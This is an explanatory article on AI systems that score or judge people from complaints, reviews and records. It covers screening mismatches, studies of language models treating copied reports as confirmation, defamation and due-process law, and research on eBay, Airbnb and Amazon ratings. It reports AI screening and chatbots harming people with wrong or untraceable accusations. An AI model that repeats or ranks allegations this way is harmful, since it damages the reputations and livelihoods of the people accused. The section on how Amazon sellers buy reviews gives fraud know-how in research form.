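# AI Systems as Judges of Personal Reputation and Accusation

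## What it means for an AI system to judge people by what others say of them

AI systems now gather what people report about one another in complaints, customer reviews, anonymous warnings or court records. They work out whom each report concerns, condense the reports into a summary or a score, and sometimes decide what happens to the person. Chris Robinson encountered a simple system of this kind when he applied, at 75, for a home in a California senior living community. The property manager ran his name through an automated screening program, which reportedly used AI to identify "higher-risk renters". It gave him a low score because of somebody else's littering conviction. The offender was a 33-year-old Texan who was also called Chris Robinson, and the applicant had never lived in that state. He later had the mistake put right, but he lost both the apartment and the application fee. The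 account comes from a federal class action, which The Lever's *Artificial intelligence is making the housing crisis worse* summarises.

Nobody lied about Robinson. A true record about one man reached a landlord as a mark against another.

These systems differ in how much they judge. Some only repeat allegations. For example, a chatbot tells a user that customers have accused a certain plumber of theft, and the user decides what to make of it. Others rank people by the allegations against them, as Robinson's screening program did and as the ride-hailing company Uber does with risk scores. A ranking contains no finding that anyone did anything, but a low enough rank can exclude a person as firmly as a verdict would. A few systems, such as Objection, a private AI tribunal for disputed claims, rule on who is right. A system can also move from repeating to ruling by accident, as when a chatbot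 leaves out "customers have accused him" and simply states that the plumber stole.

### Five steps, and what goes wrong at each

Whatever its ambitions, a system that judges people by reports has to get through the same five steps.

1. Collecting reports. People with something true to tell may keep quiet for fear of retaliation, which is harm, or the threat of it, for having reported. Others practise manipulation: they file, buy or fabricate reports in order to change someone's standing.
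2. Matching reports to a person. Identity matching means deciding that a report concerns one particular person and not a namesake or lookalike, and Robinson's case shows how it fails.
3. Summarising. A short version can lose the date, the outcome, the doubt in the original wording, or the fact that five comments came from one author.
4. Weighing or ranking. The system may count copies as confirmations, or ignore how rare the alleged conduct is.
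5. Acting on the result. A company may refuse, remove or expose someone who has never heard of the report and has no way to answer it.

*AI Tenant Screening* (2026), a paper from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil rights groups, reports that researchers have found hundreds of federal lawsuits in which a screening system attached somebody else's records to an applicant. It also describes a case in which the system matched the records correctly but a later step went wrong. Carmen Arroyo applied for her disabled son Mikhail to move into her building so that she could care for him. CrimSafe, a screening system, flagged a criminal record, and the application failed. Mikhail had no conviction. He had once been charged with theft, but the charge was dismissed, and the flag did not show that.

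Even a summary of what others say about someone can mislead a reader who has no way to check it. Baylor University (2026) shows its instructors how to open a page with an AI summary of students' comments on a course, followed by sections on takeaways, sentiment and recommendations. An instructor who doubts the summary can at least compare it with what they saw in class. A landlord or a stranger on a dating app usually has no such check. Each step also hides the one before it, so someone who sees only a score can't see the wrong birthday or the dismissed charge behind it.

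### Why people warn each other informally

Much of the data these systems use never passed through a court or a complaints office. A formal complaint usually requires the accuser (the person who reports another's conduct, whether or not the report is true) to give their name, spend time and often money, and risk reprisals at work. Sexual misconduct is the standard example, because so many complaints of it have had no result. An informal warning requires much less. In the 1990s a group of women in investment banking met as the Glass Ceiling Club and told one another which male colleagues preyed on young women and how to avoid them, for instance by dealing with them only on the open trading floor.

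Such warnings work as long as they circulate among few people, and the internet makes that difficult. In 2017 Moira Donegan, a former magazine editor, opened an anonymous spreadsheet where women in publishing could record allegations against men in the industry. She meant it for insiders, but it went viral and named more than seventy men by the time she took it down. One of them sued her and thirty unnamed contributors for $1.5 million. Donegan later wrote that the list had been valuable because it had no power to enforce anything. A system that scores people from such a list gives it that power. Informal warnings also miss people. Jenna Wortham, a Black writer with ten years in New York media, wrote that the leaked list was the first such warning to reach her.

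A mistake can harm three groups of people. The accused, meaning the person whose conduct someone reports, is harmed by a false positive, in which the system treats an innocent person as guilty. A false negative, in which it treats a guilty person as innocent, can harm anyone a true warning would have protected, such as the next tenant, passenger or colleague. Accusers can face exposure, retaliation or a lawsuit after either error, and even when the system judges the accused correctly.

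People accused by an AI system may never learn where the harm to them came from. The philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, list damaged reputation, shame, and quiet blacklisting from jobs, loans and housing. Their main case is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who had published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's chatbot. Other companies' chatbots later produced hostile assessments of him, and Krueger and Osler could not trace these to any human writer who had made the same charges. Roose found out because friends and readers sent him screenshots, and unlike most people, he could respond in a newspaper. True reports can also do lasting damage. Krueger and Osler retell the story of a man in his thirties whose brief imprisonment as a juvenile kept surfacing in searches for his name, and he lost jobs and relationships because of it.

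### What one accusation is worth

How far should an accusation move anyone's opinion? Arithmetic gives part of the answer. All the figures below are invented.

Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 people in some trade have done a certain wrong. That 1% is the base rate, which is how common the alleged conduct is among all the people who could be accused of it. So 100 people are guilty and 9,900 are innocent. Suppose also that 30% of the guilty are accused, and that 1% of the innocent are accused through malice, error or a mistaken name. The accused then include 30 guilty people and 99 innocent ones. An accusation greatly raises the probability of guilt, from 1% to about 23% (30 out of 129), but more than three quarters of the accused are innocent.

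If a second possible accuser has the same chances of accusing a guilty or an innocent person, and did not copy the first accuser and was not prompted or influenced by them, the two reports are independent. Both would accuse a guilty person with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, which is 9 of the 100 guilty people. Both would accuse an innocent person with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is an expected 0.99 of the 9,900 innocent people. The probability that someone accused by both is guilty is therefore 9 / 9.99, or about 90%.

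If the second accuser instead just repeats what the first one said, everyone with one accusation, guilty or innocent, now has two, and the result is still 30 out of 129.

| What the system has received | Guilty people (of 100) | Innocent people (of 9,900) | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accusation | 30 | 99 | 23% |
| Two independent accusations | 9 | about 1 | 90% |
| Two accusations, one copied from the other | 30 | 99 | 23% |

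If a guilty person has a 30% chance of drawing an independent accusation and an innocent person has a 1% chance, each such accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by thirty. A copied accusation is equally likely in both cases, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

Even a little copying between accusers makes a second accusation much weaker evidence. Suppose an accusation has a 10% chance of prompting a copy, whatever the truth, and the second accuser otherwise acts independently. A guilty person with one accusation then gets another with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37, and an innocent one with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109. About 11 guilty and 11 innocent people end up with two accusations each, so the probability that someone accused twice is guilty falls from 90% to 51%.

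The example also shows that a more cautious system misses more guilty people. If the system acts on a single accusation, it acts against 99 innocent people and misses 70 guilty ones. If it waits for two independent accusations, as Callisto, a sealed register of sexual assault reports, does before opening them, it acts against about one innocent person and misses 91 guilty ones. Which rule is better depends on the action, since a lifetime ban should need stronger evidence than a private word of caution. It also depends on the base rate. If 10% of people were guilty instead of 1%, a single accusation would already give a 77% probability of guilt. For most kinds of misconduct, nobody knows precisely what the base rate is or how often innocent people are accused, so a system that shows "90%" beside a name is probably giving a more precise figure than the evidence justifies.

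### Copies and confirmations

Language models, the AI systems that generate text for chatbots and AI search answers, often treat copies of a report as independent confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, so the models had only the supplied reports to go on. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the falsehoods after one report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets. The larger phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, which is a different and arguably worse failing. A note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to Llama or phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same note, accepted none of the falsehoods.

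These were news items, not complaints, and two of the four models were small enough to run locally. Stronger models do better. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 scenarios in which several web pages agree on a fact about an invented subject, but all of them trace back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Seven of the twelve models tested presented the fact as established in 29% to 96% of scenarios. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 0% to 5%, and still accepted most claims that had two real, independent sources. But two of those five, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly reacted to how uncertain the original post sounded. When Jiao and colleagues rewrote every page in the same neutral tone, so that only the chain of citations revealed the common source, both models accepted most of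 the copied claims.

Exact repetition may be easier for AI systems to handle than rewording. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models heavily discounted word-for-word repeats. But in tests by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of falsehoods backed by three identical reports and all of those backed by three differently worded ones. In the same tests, a standard detector of near-duplicate text linked none of 200 machine-reworded articles to their originals. Accusations tend to spread in people's own words, so the weakness with rewording is the one that matters here. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that telling a family of models to consider how credible and how repetitive their sources were reduced the effect of repetition but did not remove it.

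A model can judge sources correctly and then lose that judgement in its summary. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sources, it marked 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly. They then passed only its written summary to the next step, and 76 of the 100 final answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to 3. For accusations, this suggests recording who told whom in a separate field that stays with the report, though these experiments did not test that on accusations. It would not help against accusers who agree on a story in advance and each tell it separately, which Metales and colleagues call an open problem.

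### Defamation and due process

Two bodies of law bear on all of this, and both work differently from what people tend to expect.

Defamation is a false statement of fact about a person, made to others, that harms their reputation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Defamation*, a guide from the digital rights group, lists its elements in American law, taken from a standard restatement of the common law. The statement must be false and damaging and must concern the person who sues. Someone must have published it, which only means passing it to a third party, without a legal privilege to do so. The publisher must have been at least negligent. There must also be harm, although the law presumes it for some kinds of statement. Details vary from state to state, but a true statement is not defamatory in any of them, however much it hurts, as the Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation* stresses.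 Robinson's case would probably have depended on fault. The conviction reported to the landlord was not his, and he lost a home, but he would still have had to show that somebody had been careless.

English law does not require intent to defame, and it treats anyone who repeats a libel as in principle as responsible as its author. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, regard this second rule as central for online publishing. "We only repeated what others said" is therefore a weak excuse in principle, though many legal systems shield platforms that merely host what their users post. It is less settled whether a language model's own words can defame anyone. Some lawyers hold that text without a mind behind it expresses nothing, and so cannot carry a defamatory meaning. Binns and Edwards reply that American courts have protected automated search results as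 speech, and that it is hard to grant machine output the value of speech while denying that it can damage a reputation. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), existing defamation law can handle such cases.

Defamation law concerns whether a statement was false, while due process concerns whether a decision was made fairly. The parts of due process are notice, access to the evidence, a chance to answer, an impartial judge, reasons and an appeal. The Constitution Annotated's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022), from the official commentary on the US Constitution, traces most of them to Supreme Court rulings. Notice must reach the person in time and make clear what is at stake and how to object. The person must learn the other side's claims and be able to respond. In 1959 the Court explained that this matters most when the evidence is other people's word, because witnesses may misremember,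 lie or act from malice, and the accused can hardly show it without confronting them. The decision maker must have no stake in the result, must rely only on what was presented at the hearing and should give reasons. An appeal is the least strictly required of these parts, and the Court has at times let a hearing on appeal make up for one missing earlier.

How much of this a person can demand depends on what the body does. In 1960 the Supreme Court let the Civil Rights Commission withhold the names of accusers from officials accused of discrimination, because the Commission investigated and did not adjudicate. Congress later decided that the accused needed more protection, and since 1970 the Commission has had to give anyone its evidence defames or incriminates a chance to be heard before publishing it. An AI system that repeats allegations differs in the same way from one that rules on them,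 but Congress concluded that publishing can by itself do enough harm to require a hearing.

But none of it binds a private company. The Fourteenth Amendment restrains the states, and *State Action Doctrine* explains that the Constitution's provisions apply to government and not to private people or organisations, with the single exception of the ban on slavery. A city housing office that refused Robinson a home because of a stranger's conviction might have had to answer for it under the Constitution, but the company behind the screening program did not. Any notice, explanation or appeal that a private system gives the accused has to come from a statute, a contract or the company's own choice.

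## eBay and Airbnb: how fear of retaliation distorts ratings

Economists know more about reputation systems in online marketplaces than about most others, because a marketplace records every sale, rated or not, and can change its rules and observe the effects. eBay, where strangers trade with one another, has run such a system since February 1996. At first, any user could rate any other. From February 2000, only the buyer and seller in a sale could rate each other, and each rating had to be about that sale, according to *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016).

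### Why a complaint invited a complaint

After a sale, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative and add a short comment. Each rating appeared on the site at once, so whoever waited could read the other's rating first. eBay removed a rating only if a court ordered it, if the buyer had not paid, or if both sides agreed to withdraw it. Each user's feedback score was the number of positive ratings from different users minus the number of negative ones.

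Most of the risk lay with the buyer, who paid before knowing whether the goods would arrive and match the description. A seller who had been paid had little to complain about, but could still answer a negative rating with one of their own. This hurt buyers because the feedback score combined their ratings as buyers and as sellers, and about 65% of the users studied in *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) had been both. Some sellers probably retaliated in anger. Others may have wanted future buyers to see from their record that they retaliated. Retaliating also gave sellers bargaining power, since a buyer with a fresh negative rating was more likely to agree that both sides should withdraw their ratings.

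Bolton and colleagues looked for retaliation in about 700,000 sales in seven countries from 2006 and 2007. The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.35 when the buyer wrote second and 0.88 when the seller did. The order would not have mattered if the two sides had rated independently. Shared disappointment over a bad sale does not explain the gap either, because it does not depend on who writes first. Where both sides were critical, the seller wrote second in more than 85% of cases. Half of the sellers who answered one negative rating with another did so within about 18 hours, while those who gave a negative rating after receiving a positive one took a median of three days.

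Mutual criticism was nevertheless rare, occurring in less than 1.2% of the sales in which both sides left a rating. But the threat of retaliation changed what buyers wrote. Some left no rating, while others waited until the seller had rated them positively and could no longer retaliate. When a buyer criticised a seller who had rated them positively, the buyer had written second more than 70% of the time. Records ended up almost entirely positive, and 67% of the 742,829 users with at least one rating had a score of 100% positive.

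Returning ratings in kind also gave people a reason to leave them, since a rating mostly benefits strangers. Sellers often promised a positive rating in exchange for one. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left ratings. If they had decided independently, both sides would have left a rating in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. A change that stopped retaliation could easily stop these exchanges too.

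### What the silent buyers thought

In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) used data from 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins in 2002 to estimate how many bad sales went unreported. Buyers had rated 68% of these sales, and 99% of their ratings were positive.

Dellarocas and Wood assumed that each side came away satisfied, mildly dissatisfied or very dissatisfied, and then either gave the matching rating or stayed silent. With three possible ratings and silence on each side, there are sixteen combinations, and each one yields an equation. For example, the proportion of sales with two positive ratings equals the proportion in which both sides were satisfied, times the probability that a satisfied buyer writes, times the probability that a satisfied seller writes. Sixteen equations contain fifteen unknowns, and Dellarocas and Wood found the values that best reproduced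 the actual counts. Applied to 1,000 buyers, their estimates look like this:

| Buyer's experience | Buyers | Leave a rating | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 815 | 672 | 143 |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 174 | 3 | 171 |
| Very dissatisfied | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 680 | 320 |

The 680 ratings are 99% positive, like the real ones, although 185 of the 1,000 buyers were unhappy, including more than half of those who left no rating.

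A more detailed version of the model also took into account who wrote first and when. It estimated that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. It also showed that after a seller posted praise, satisfied buyers posted praise at more than three times their previous rate, and mildly dissatisfied buyers posted criticism at about a third of theirs. Very dissatisfied buyers became two and a half times as likely to complain at any given moment, presumably because the seller could no longer retaliate. Once a buyer had complained, a seller with a real grievance became about five times as likely to voice it.

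Fear of retaliation can't fully explain why dissatisfied buyers stayed silent. Among buyers who had not yet received a rating, an estimated 79% of the very dissatisfied complained (though the margin of error runs from 52% to 97%), compared with fewer than 3% of the mildly dissatisfied. Retaliation would have hurt both groups equally, so many mildly dissatisfied buyers probably did not think a complaint was worth the trouble.

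These estimates cover only coins and depend on the assumption that nobody praises a sale that disappointed them. Some of the unhappy buyers had also misunderstood how eBay worked, so the share of unhappy buyers, one in five, does not measure the share of bad sellers.

Unhappy buyers were also far more willing to criticise a seller who already had negative ratings, which affects how much weight a second complaint deserves. Each complaint may be sincere, but the complaints are not independent reports, because early ones encourage later ones. Two sellers who disappoint the same number of buyers can therefore end up with very different records if one happens to get a complaint early.

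### Two repairs in the laboratory

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on how to fix its system and compared two proposals. The *hidden* system concealed each side's rating until both had submitted one or the deadline had passed. The *one-way* system kept the open ratings but let buyers add a detailed rating of the seller that the seller could not trace or answer.

In April 2007 they tested both against the existing open system, with 192 students trading for real money. In each of 60 rounds, a seller offered a good to three bidders, took the winner's payment, and then chose how much of the promised quality to deliver, from 0% to 100%. Both sides could then pay a small fee to rate each other. Payment was automatic, so buyers could not cheat, and any negative rating from a seller had to be retaliation.

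| | Open ratings | Hidden ratings | Open plus one-way detailed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Gain in efficiency over open ratings | n/a | 16% (not significant) | 27% |
| Chance that a seller with a score of 10 delivers high quality | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |

Efficiency here means the share of the trades' possible value that people realised, which was 47% under open ratings. Both repairs made a good score far more informative. Buyers praised perfect goods and condemned terrible ones under all three systems, but under the repairs they had less reason to fear retaliation and rated goods between 40% and 99% of the promised quality more harshly. Newcomers also gained, because trusting a seller was profitable on average from a feedback score of 1 under either repair, but only from a score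 of 6 under open ratings.

The experiment probably makes the hidden system look better than it would be in practice, as Bolton and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike the students in the experiment, a dishonest seller on a real site can keep a buyer's complaint hidden until the deadline by never writing a review, and cheat other buyers in the meantime.

### What eBay changed in 2007 and 2008

eBay chose the one-way detailed ratings and introduced them in spring 2007. Buyers could now give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, the seller's communication, the speed of shipping and the shipping charges. eBay showed only the averages, and only after a seller had at least ten ratings, so that sellers could not work out who had given what.

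The new system let Bolton and colleagues measure directly how much the hiding reduced retaliation. When a buyer openly gave a negative rating, the seller responded with a negative one 46.8% of the time. When a buyer gave one star in the detailed ratings but a positive open rating, the seller did so only 0.4% of the time. About 15% of buyers whose detailed ratings averaged one star gave the same seller a positive open rating, as did 30% of those whose detailed ratings averaged two. This contradicts Dellarocas and Wood's assumption, but averages of one or two stars made up just under 2% of all detailed ratings, so the resulting error is probably small.

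The open ratings hardly changed and remained the more prominent ones. In May 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers anything but a positive rating. It said when announcing the change that sellers left retaliatory ratings eight times as often as buyers.

Klein and colleagues measured what followed. From 2006 to 2009, they tracked about 15,000 users who had been selling laptops, music players, model trains, trading cards, or food and wine. eBay did not change its detailed ratings in 2008, so they could use them as a consistent measure of sellers' conduct. The average rose by about 0.06 stars from 4.71, a fifth of the distance to a perfect five. Sellers rated below the median improved by 0.09 stars and the rest by 0.03. Sellers did not leave eBay in greater numbers, and Klein and colleagues concluded that poor sellers had mostly improved their service, which must have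 been easier for them than leaving. The study compares ratings before and after the change and has no control group. The best evidence that the change caused the improvement is that the average had been flat until then and began to rise right afterward.

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan studied the same change in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, but attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or losing market share, and only the rest to better behaviour. Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Klein and colleagues treated a seller as gone only when new ratings stopped altogether, so they would not count a bad seller who stayed but sold half as much as an exit, even though buyers would be better off. Both teams found that letting buyers complain more freely led to better transactions.

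The new rule took away sellers' own means of reporting bad buyers. eBay sellers had described buyers who threatened them with a bad rating to get concessions, and the rule did not stop this. eBay later made further changes to limit such abuse. Bolton and colleagues judged that buyers had fewer opportunities to cheat than sellers did and that bad buyers were not a critical problem for eBay, which made a one-sided rule acceptable there.

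### Airbnb hides reviews until both sides have written

A one-way rating system suits a site where only one side can do much harm. On Airbnb, where people rent out their homes, hosts have good reason to want to know how a guest treated the last apartment. Reviews there can also do more damage because, as Holtz and Fradkin point out in *Tit for Tat?*, platforms use them to remove bad users as well as to inform others.

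Hiding both reviews until both sides have written lets buyers and sellers rate each other but stops either from answering one review with another. Bolton and colleagues collected mixed evidence from two sites that had already tried it. MercadoLivre, a Brazilian marketplace partly owned by eBay, hid ratings for 21 days, and 18.7% of its buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, against 1.4% on eBay in the United States. The Brazilian figure is close to Dellarocas and Wood's estimate of how many buyers are unhappy, though slower post or less reliable payment in Brazil could also explain part of the difference. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, switched from open to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings dropped from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating stayed about the same, and programmers received fewer ratings than before.

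*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports an experiment that Airbnb ran. For one group of users, the site published each review as soon as it was submitted. For the other, it hid both reviews until host and guest had each submitted theirs. Hiding reviews reduced both retaliation and the return of favours, and ratings fell as a result. It also brought in more reviews. Grewal had worked at Airbnb, and the preprint lists the company as her employer.

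The rise in reviews contradicts the laboratory result, where hiding ratings made people write less. The likely reason is that an Airbnb guest had to write a review to see what the host had said, while the students gained nothing by writing except the chance to inform others. Fradkin and colleagues attribute the extra reviews to curiosity about the other side's review, to users' wish to make their own feedback visible to others, or to both. This suggests that a design can make up for removing one reason to report by adding another.

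Better reporting does not always improve conduct. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) describes another Airbnb experiment, in which the company offered guests a coupon for reviewing homes that had no reviews yet. The offer produced more reviews, which were more negative on average. It changed the kinds of bookings guests made, but not the number of nights sold or the measured quality of the stays.

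### Counting the silence

Hiding reviews deals with fear but not with the buyer who simply can't be bothered. For that, a marketplace can use the information it has about sales that nobody rated. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed a measure for eBay called effective percent positive, which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, rated or not. An invented example shows how much this can change:

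| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Ratings received | 60 | 85 |
| Positive ratings | 59 | 82 |
| Positive ratings as a share of ratings | 98.3% | 96.5% |
| Positive ratings as a share of sales | 59% | 82% |

Counting every sale puts B well ahead of A, although A scores higher by the usual percentage. A had one open complaint and 40 silent buyers, while B had three open complaints and 15 silent buyers. If the silent buyers resembled those in the coin auctions, a little over half of them were unhappy, so A had about 23 unhappy customers in total and B had about 11.

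Chicago Booth's *Making a Bid for More Accurate eBay Seller Profiles* describes a field experiment in which Nosko and Tadelis then tested the measure. They changed eBay's search ranking so that one group of buyers saw more sellers with a high effective percent positive, and left another group's results unchanged. The first group was significantly more likely to buy on eBay again. Repeat buying is a good test because buyers can leave after a bad purchase without explaining why or risking retaliation.

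Dellarocas and Wood found that buyers were less likely to rate experienced sellers, whether the sale had gone well or badly, so the measure, which divides by all sales, makes these sellers look worse than they are. Publishing it would probably also lead sellers to pester customers for praise or pay for it. Dellarocas and Wood still wanted eBay to show how many of a user's sales had gone unrated, so that buyers could decide for themselves what the missing ratings meant.

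### Why ratings drift upwards

Ratings can lose meaning even when nobody retaliates. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) shows that average seller ratings rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Some of the rise came from better service. An earlier working paper, Filippas and Horton's *Reputation in the Long-Run*, attributes at least 35% to 45% of the rise in one marketplace to raters lowering their standards.

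Their explanation starts with how future customers read a score. Suppose most sellers have an average of 4.5 stars. A rating of 4 pulls a seller below that average, so a mildly disappointed buyer who does not want to harm the seller gives a 5. When enough buyers do this, the average rises to 4.7. A 4.5 now looks bad to customers, and the next buyer feels more pressure to give a 5. The process stops only near the top of the scale, where a 5 can mean anything from "excellent" to "acceptable".

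The evidence for this account comes from a marketplace that added a new kind of feedback. Raters were candid while the feedback was private, but scores began to rise when the site made it public. Guilt about harming someone seems to have influenced these raters more than fear of that person. Hiding reviews until both sides have written them doesn't reduce that guilt, because the reviews still become public.

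If an AI system that ranks people by such scores treats four stars as a good result, or compares a score from years ago with one from last week, it will misjudge people whose raters used the scale differently.

### From sales to accusations

Several of these findings probably also apply to reports of misconduct. Fear of retaliation can distort reports even when retaliation almost never happens, so a system that counts only open reprisals will underestimate the problem. Where complaining is dangerous, a clean record is weak evidence of good conduct. The fall from 46.8% to 0.4% shows how much a platform can achieve by keeping the accused from learning who complained.

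Marketplaces have advantages that accusations lack, however, beginning with the number of reports. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) calculate that after 25 transactions buyers can tell a good eBay seller from a bad one with more than 95% accuracy, despite the bias in ratings. Buyers can learn this quickly only because bad sellers disappoint people often. Suppose instead that a man assaults one in 200 of the people he meets alone, and that 30% of them report it. After 25 such meetings, about 96% of men like him would still have no reports against them, and more data of the same sort would help only slowly.

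Complaints of misconduct also can't be turned into a rate, because no one knows the total number of interactions. eBay knows how many sales a person has made, and Dellarocas and Wood note that an insurance company would know how many patients a doctor has treated. No one keeps a list of the evenings a manager has spent alone with junior colleagues, and even if someone did, the lack of a complaint after an ordinary evening would not be evidence of anything. Sales also leave evidence. In buyers' negative ratings of coin sellers, the most common complaint (40%) was that the goods had never arrived, which a delivery record can often confirm. Misconduct often has no witness besides the two people who disagree about it.

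eBay hid its complainants by averaging at least ten of them together. A single accusation of something that happened on a particular night tells the accused exactly who made it, even with the name removed. The accused can then retaliate outside the platform, where its rules do not reach. Dellarocas and Wood already mention doctors who sued patients over online comments, and people who report assault, such as those Callisto serves, may have more than a lawsuit to fear.

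The one-way rule transfers least well. eBay could silence sellers because they usually risked no more than a lost sale. A person accused of theft or assault has far more at stake, and a chance to answer is a basic element of due process. A system can still let the accused respond to the report, and show that response to whoever decides, without letting the accused retaliate with a rating or counter-report that damages the accuser's record.

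## Bought reviews and racially skewed ratings: two more ways reports mislead

The main problem on eBay was that buyers kept quiet or softened their reviews. Other reports mislead because of what their authors want or believe. Some sellers pay for praise, some businesses disparage their rivals, and some customers give non-white workers lower marks for equally good work. Airbnb hides reviews until both sides have written, but this doesn't prevent any of these problems.

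### How Amazon sellers buy praise

Some Amazon sellers recruit reviewers through private Facebook groups. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) reports that research assistants found these groups simply by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020 they counted about 23 groups with roughly 16,000 members each, although many people probably belonged to several. Sellers posted an average of 568 requests a day in each group. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

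A seller posts a photograph of the product, and an interested member replies by private message. The seller sends search words instead of a link, because a link might alert Amazon's fraud detection. The member finds the product, buys it at full price, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with pictures. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. Sellers also paid a commission, averaging $6.24, for about 15% of products. Amazon labels the review "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer bought the product, but many of these reviewers never used the product or even opened the box.

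He and colleagues worked out how many extra sales one such review must bring in to pay for itself. The seller gives away the product and also loses the sales tax (about 6.6% of the price), the PayPal fee (2.9%) and Amazon's commission (8% in some categories, 15% in most others). Each further sale to a genuine customer earns the price minus the production cost and the commission. For two products that both sell for $25, at the 8% rate, the sums are:

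| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $15 | $20 |
| Cost of one bought review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on each further sale | $8 | $3 |
| Further sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

If B costs more to make because it is better, the seller of the worse product has more to gain from buying reviews.

Between October 2019 and June 2020 the assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers. The team followed each product's reviews, ratings and position in Amazon's sales ranking. Few of the products were new or badly rated. Half already had at least 45 reviews, and their average rating was 4.4 stars, against 4.2 for competing products, though sellers may have raised it by buying reviews earlier. After recruiting began, the average rating of each week's new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of reviews per week nearly doubled,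 and sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week.

Many sellers advertised more and cut prices at the same time, so the reviews alone may not explain the extra sales. A sudden change in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, helped to separate the causes. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting around then and got little for their money, so these products served as a comparison group for the other 1,307. The 74 products fell by about 22% in the sales ranking, continuing a decline that had probably led their sellers to buy reviews, while the others rose by about 16%. When He and colleagues repeated the calculation as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared. The comparison group is small, but this is good evidence that bought reviews increase sales.

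Customers' later ratings are evidence against the view of some economists that bought reviews might be harmless. Dellarocas, for one, had shown in a theoretical model that good sellers could gain the most from buying reviews, which would then work like advertising. But He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a short summary of the study, reports that the average rating in new reviews fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of the new ratings two months after it ended were one star.

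Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, but half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. The deleted reviews looked, if anything, more trustworthy than those Amazon left up. They were longer and had almost twice as many photographs, and 98% carried the "Verified Purchase" label, compared with 96% of the others.

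### Planting complaints about a rival

A planted complaint is much closer to a false accusation than a bought five-star review is, since the review harms other sellers only indirectly, by making a competitor look better. He and colleagues expected few planted complaints on Amazon, because a seller who wanted to post one as a verified buyer would have to pay full price for a competitor's product, and the customers the complaint drove away would scatter among many other sellers.

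Hotels on the same street compete more directly than hotels farther apart. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared two travel sites to test whether hotels disparage their neighbours. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had used the site to book at least one night at the hotel in the previous six months. A fake review was therefore much cheaper to post on TripAdvisor.

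The study covered 2,931 hotels in American cities that ranked roughly 25th to 75th in population. For each hotel, Mayzlin and colleagues took the share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor and subtracted the share on Expedia. A bad hotel should do badly on both sites, so the subtraction largely removes the effect of its real quality. TripAdvisor's users were harsher in general, so the difference alone isn't evidence of fake reviews. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore tested whether the difference was larger for hotels with a competitor within half a kilometre, especially one with a strong motive to cheat.

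Mayzlin and colleagues expected that motive to be strongest in independent hotels with small owners. A fake review helps only one hotel, but its exposure can damage every hotel the owner has. After a hotel in the Irish Lynch group was caught soliciting positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on the hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the group.

The results fitted this expectation. The share of bad reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, was 4.7 percentage points higher for hotels near an independent competitor with a small owner than for isolated hotels. For an average hotel, with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, that is about six negative reviews on top of the 30 it would otherwise have. Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more five-star reviews than chain hotels with large owners.

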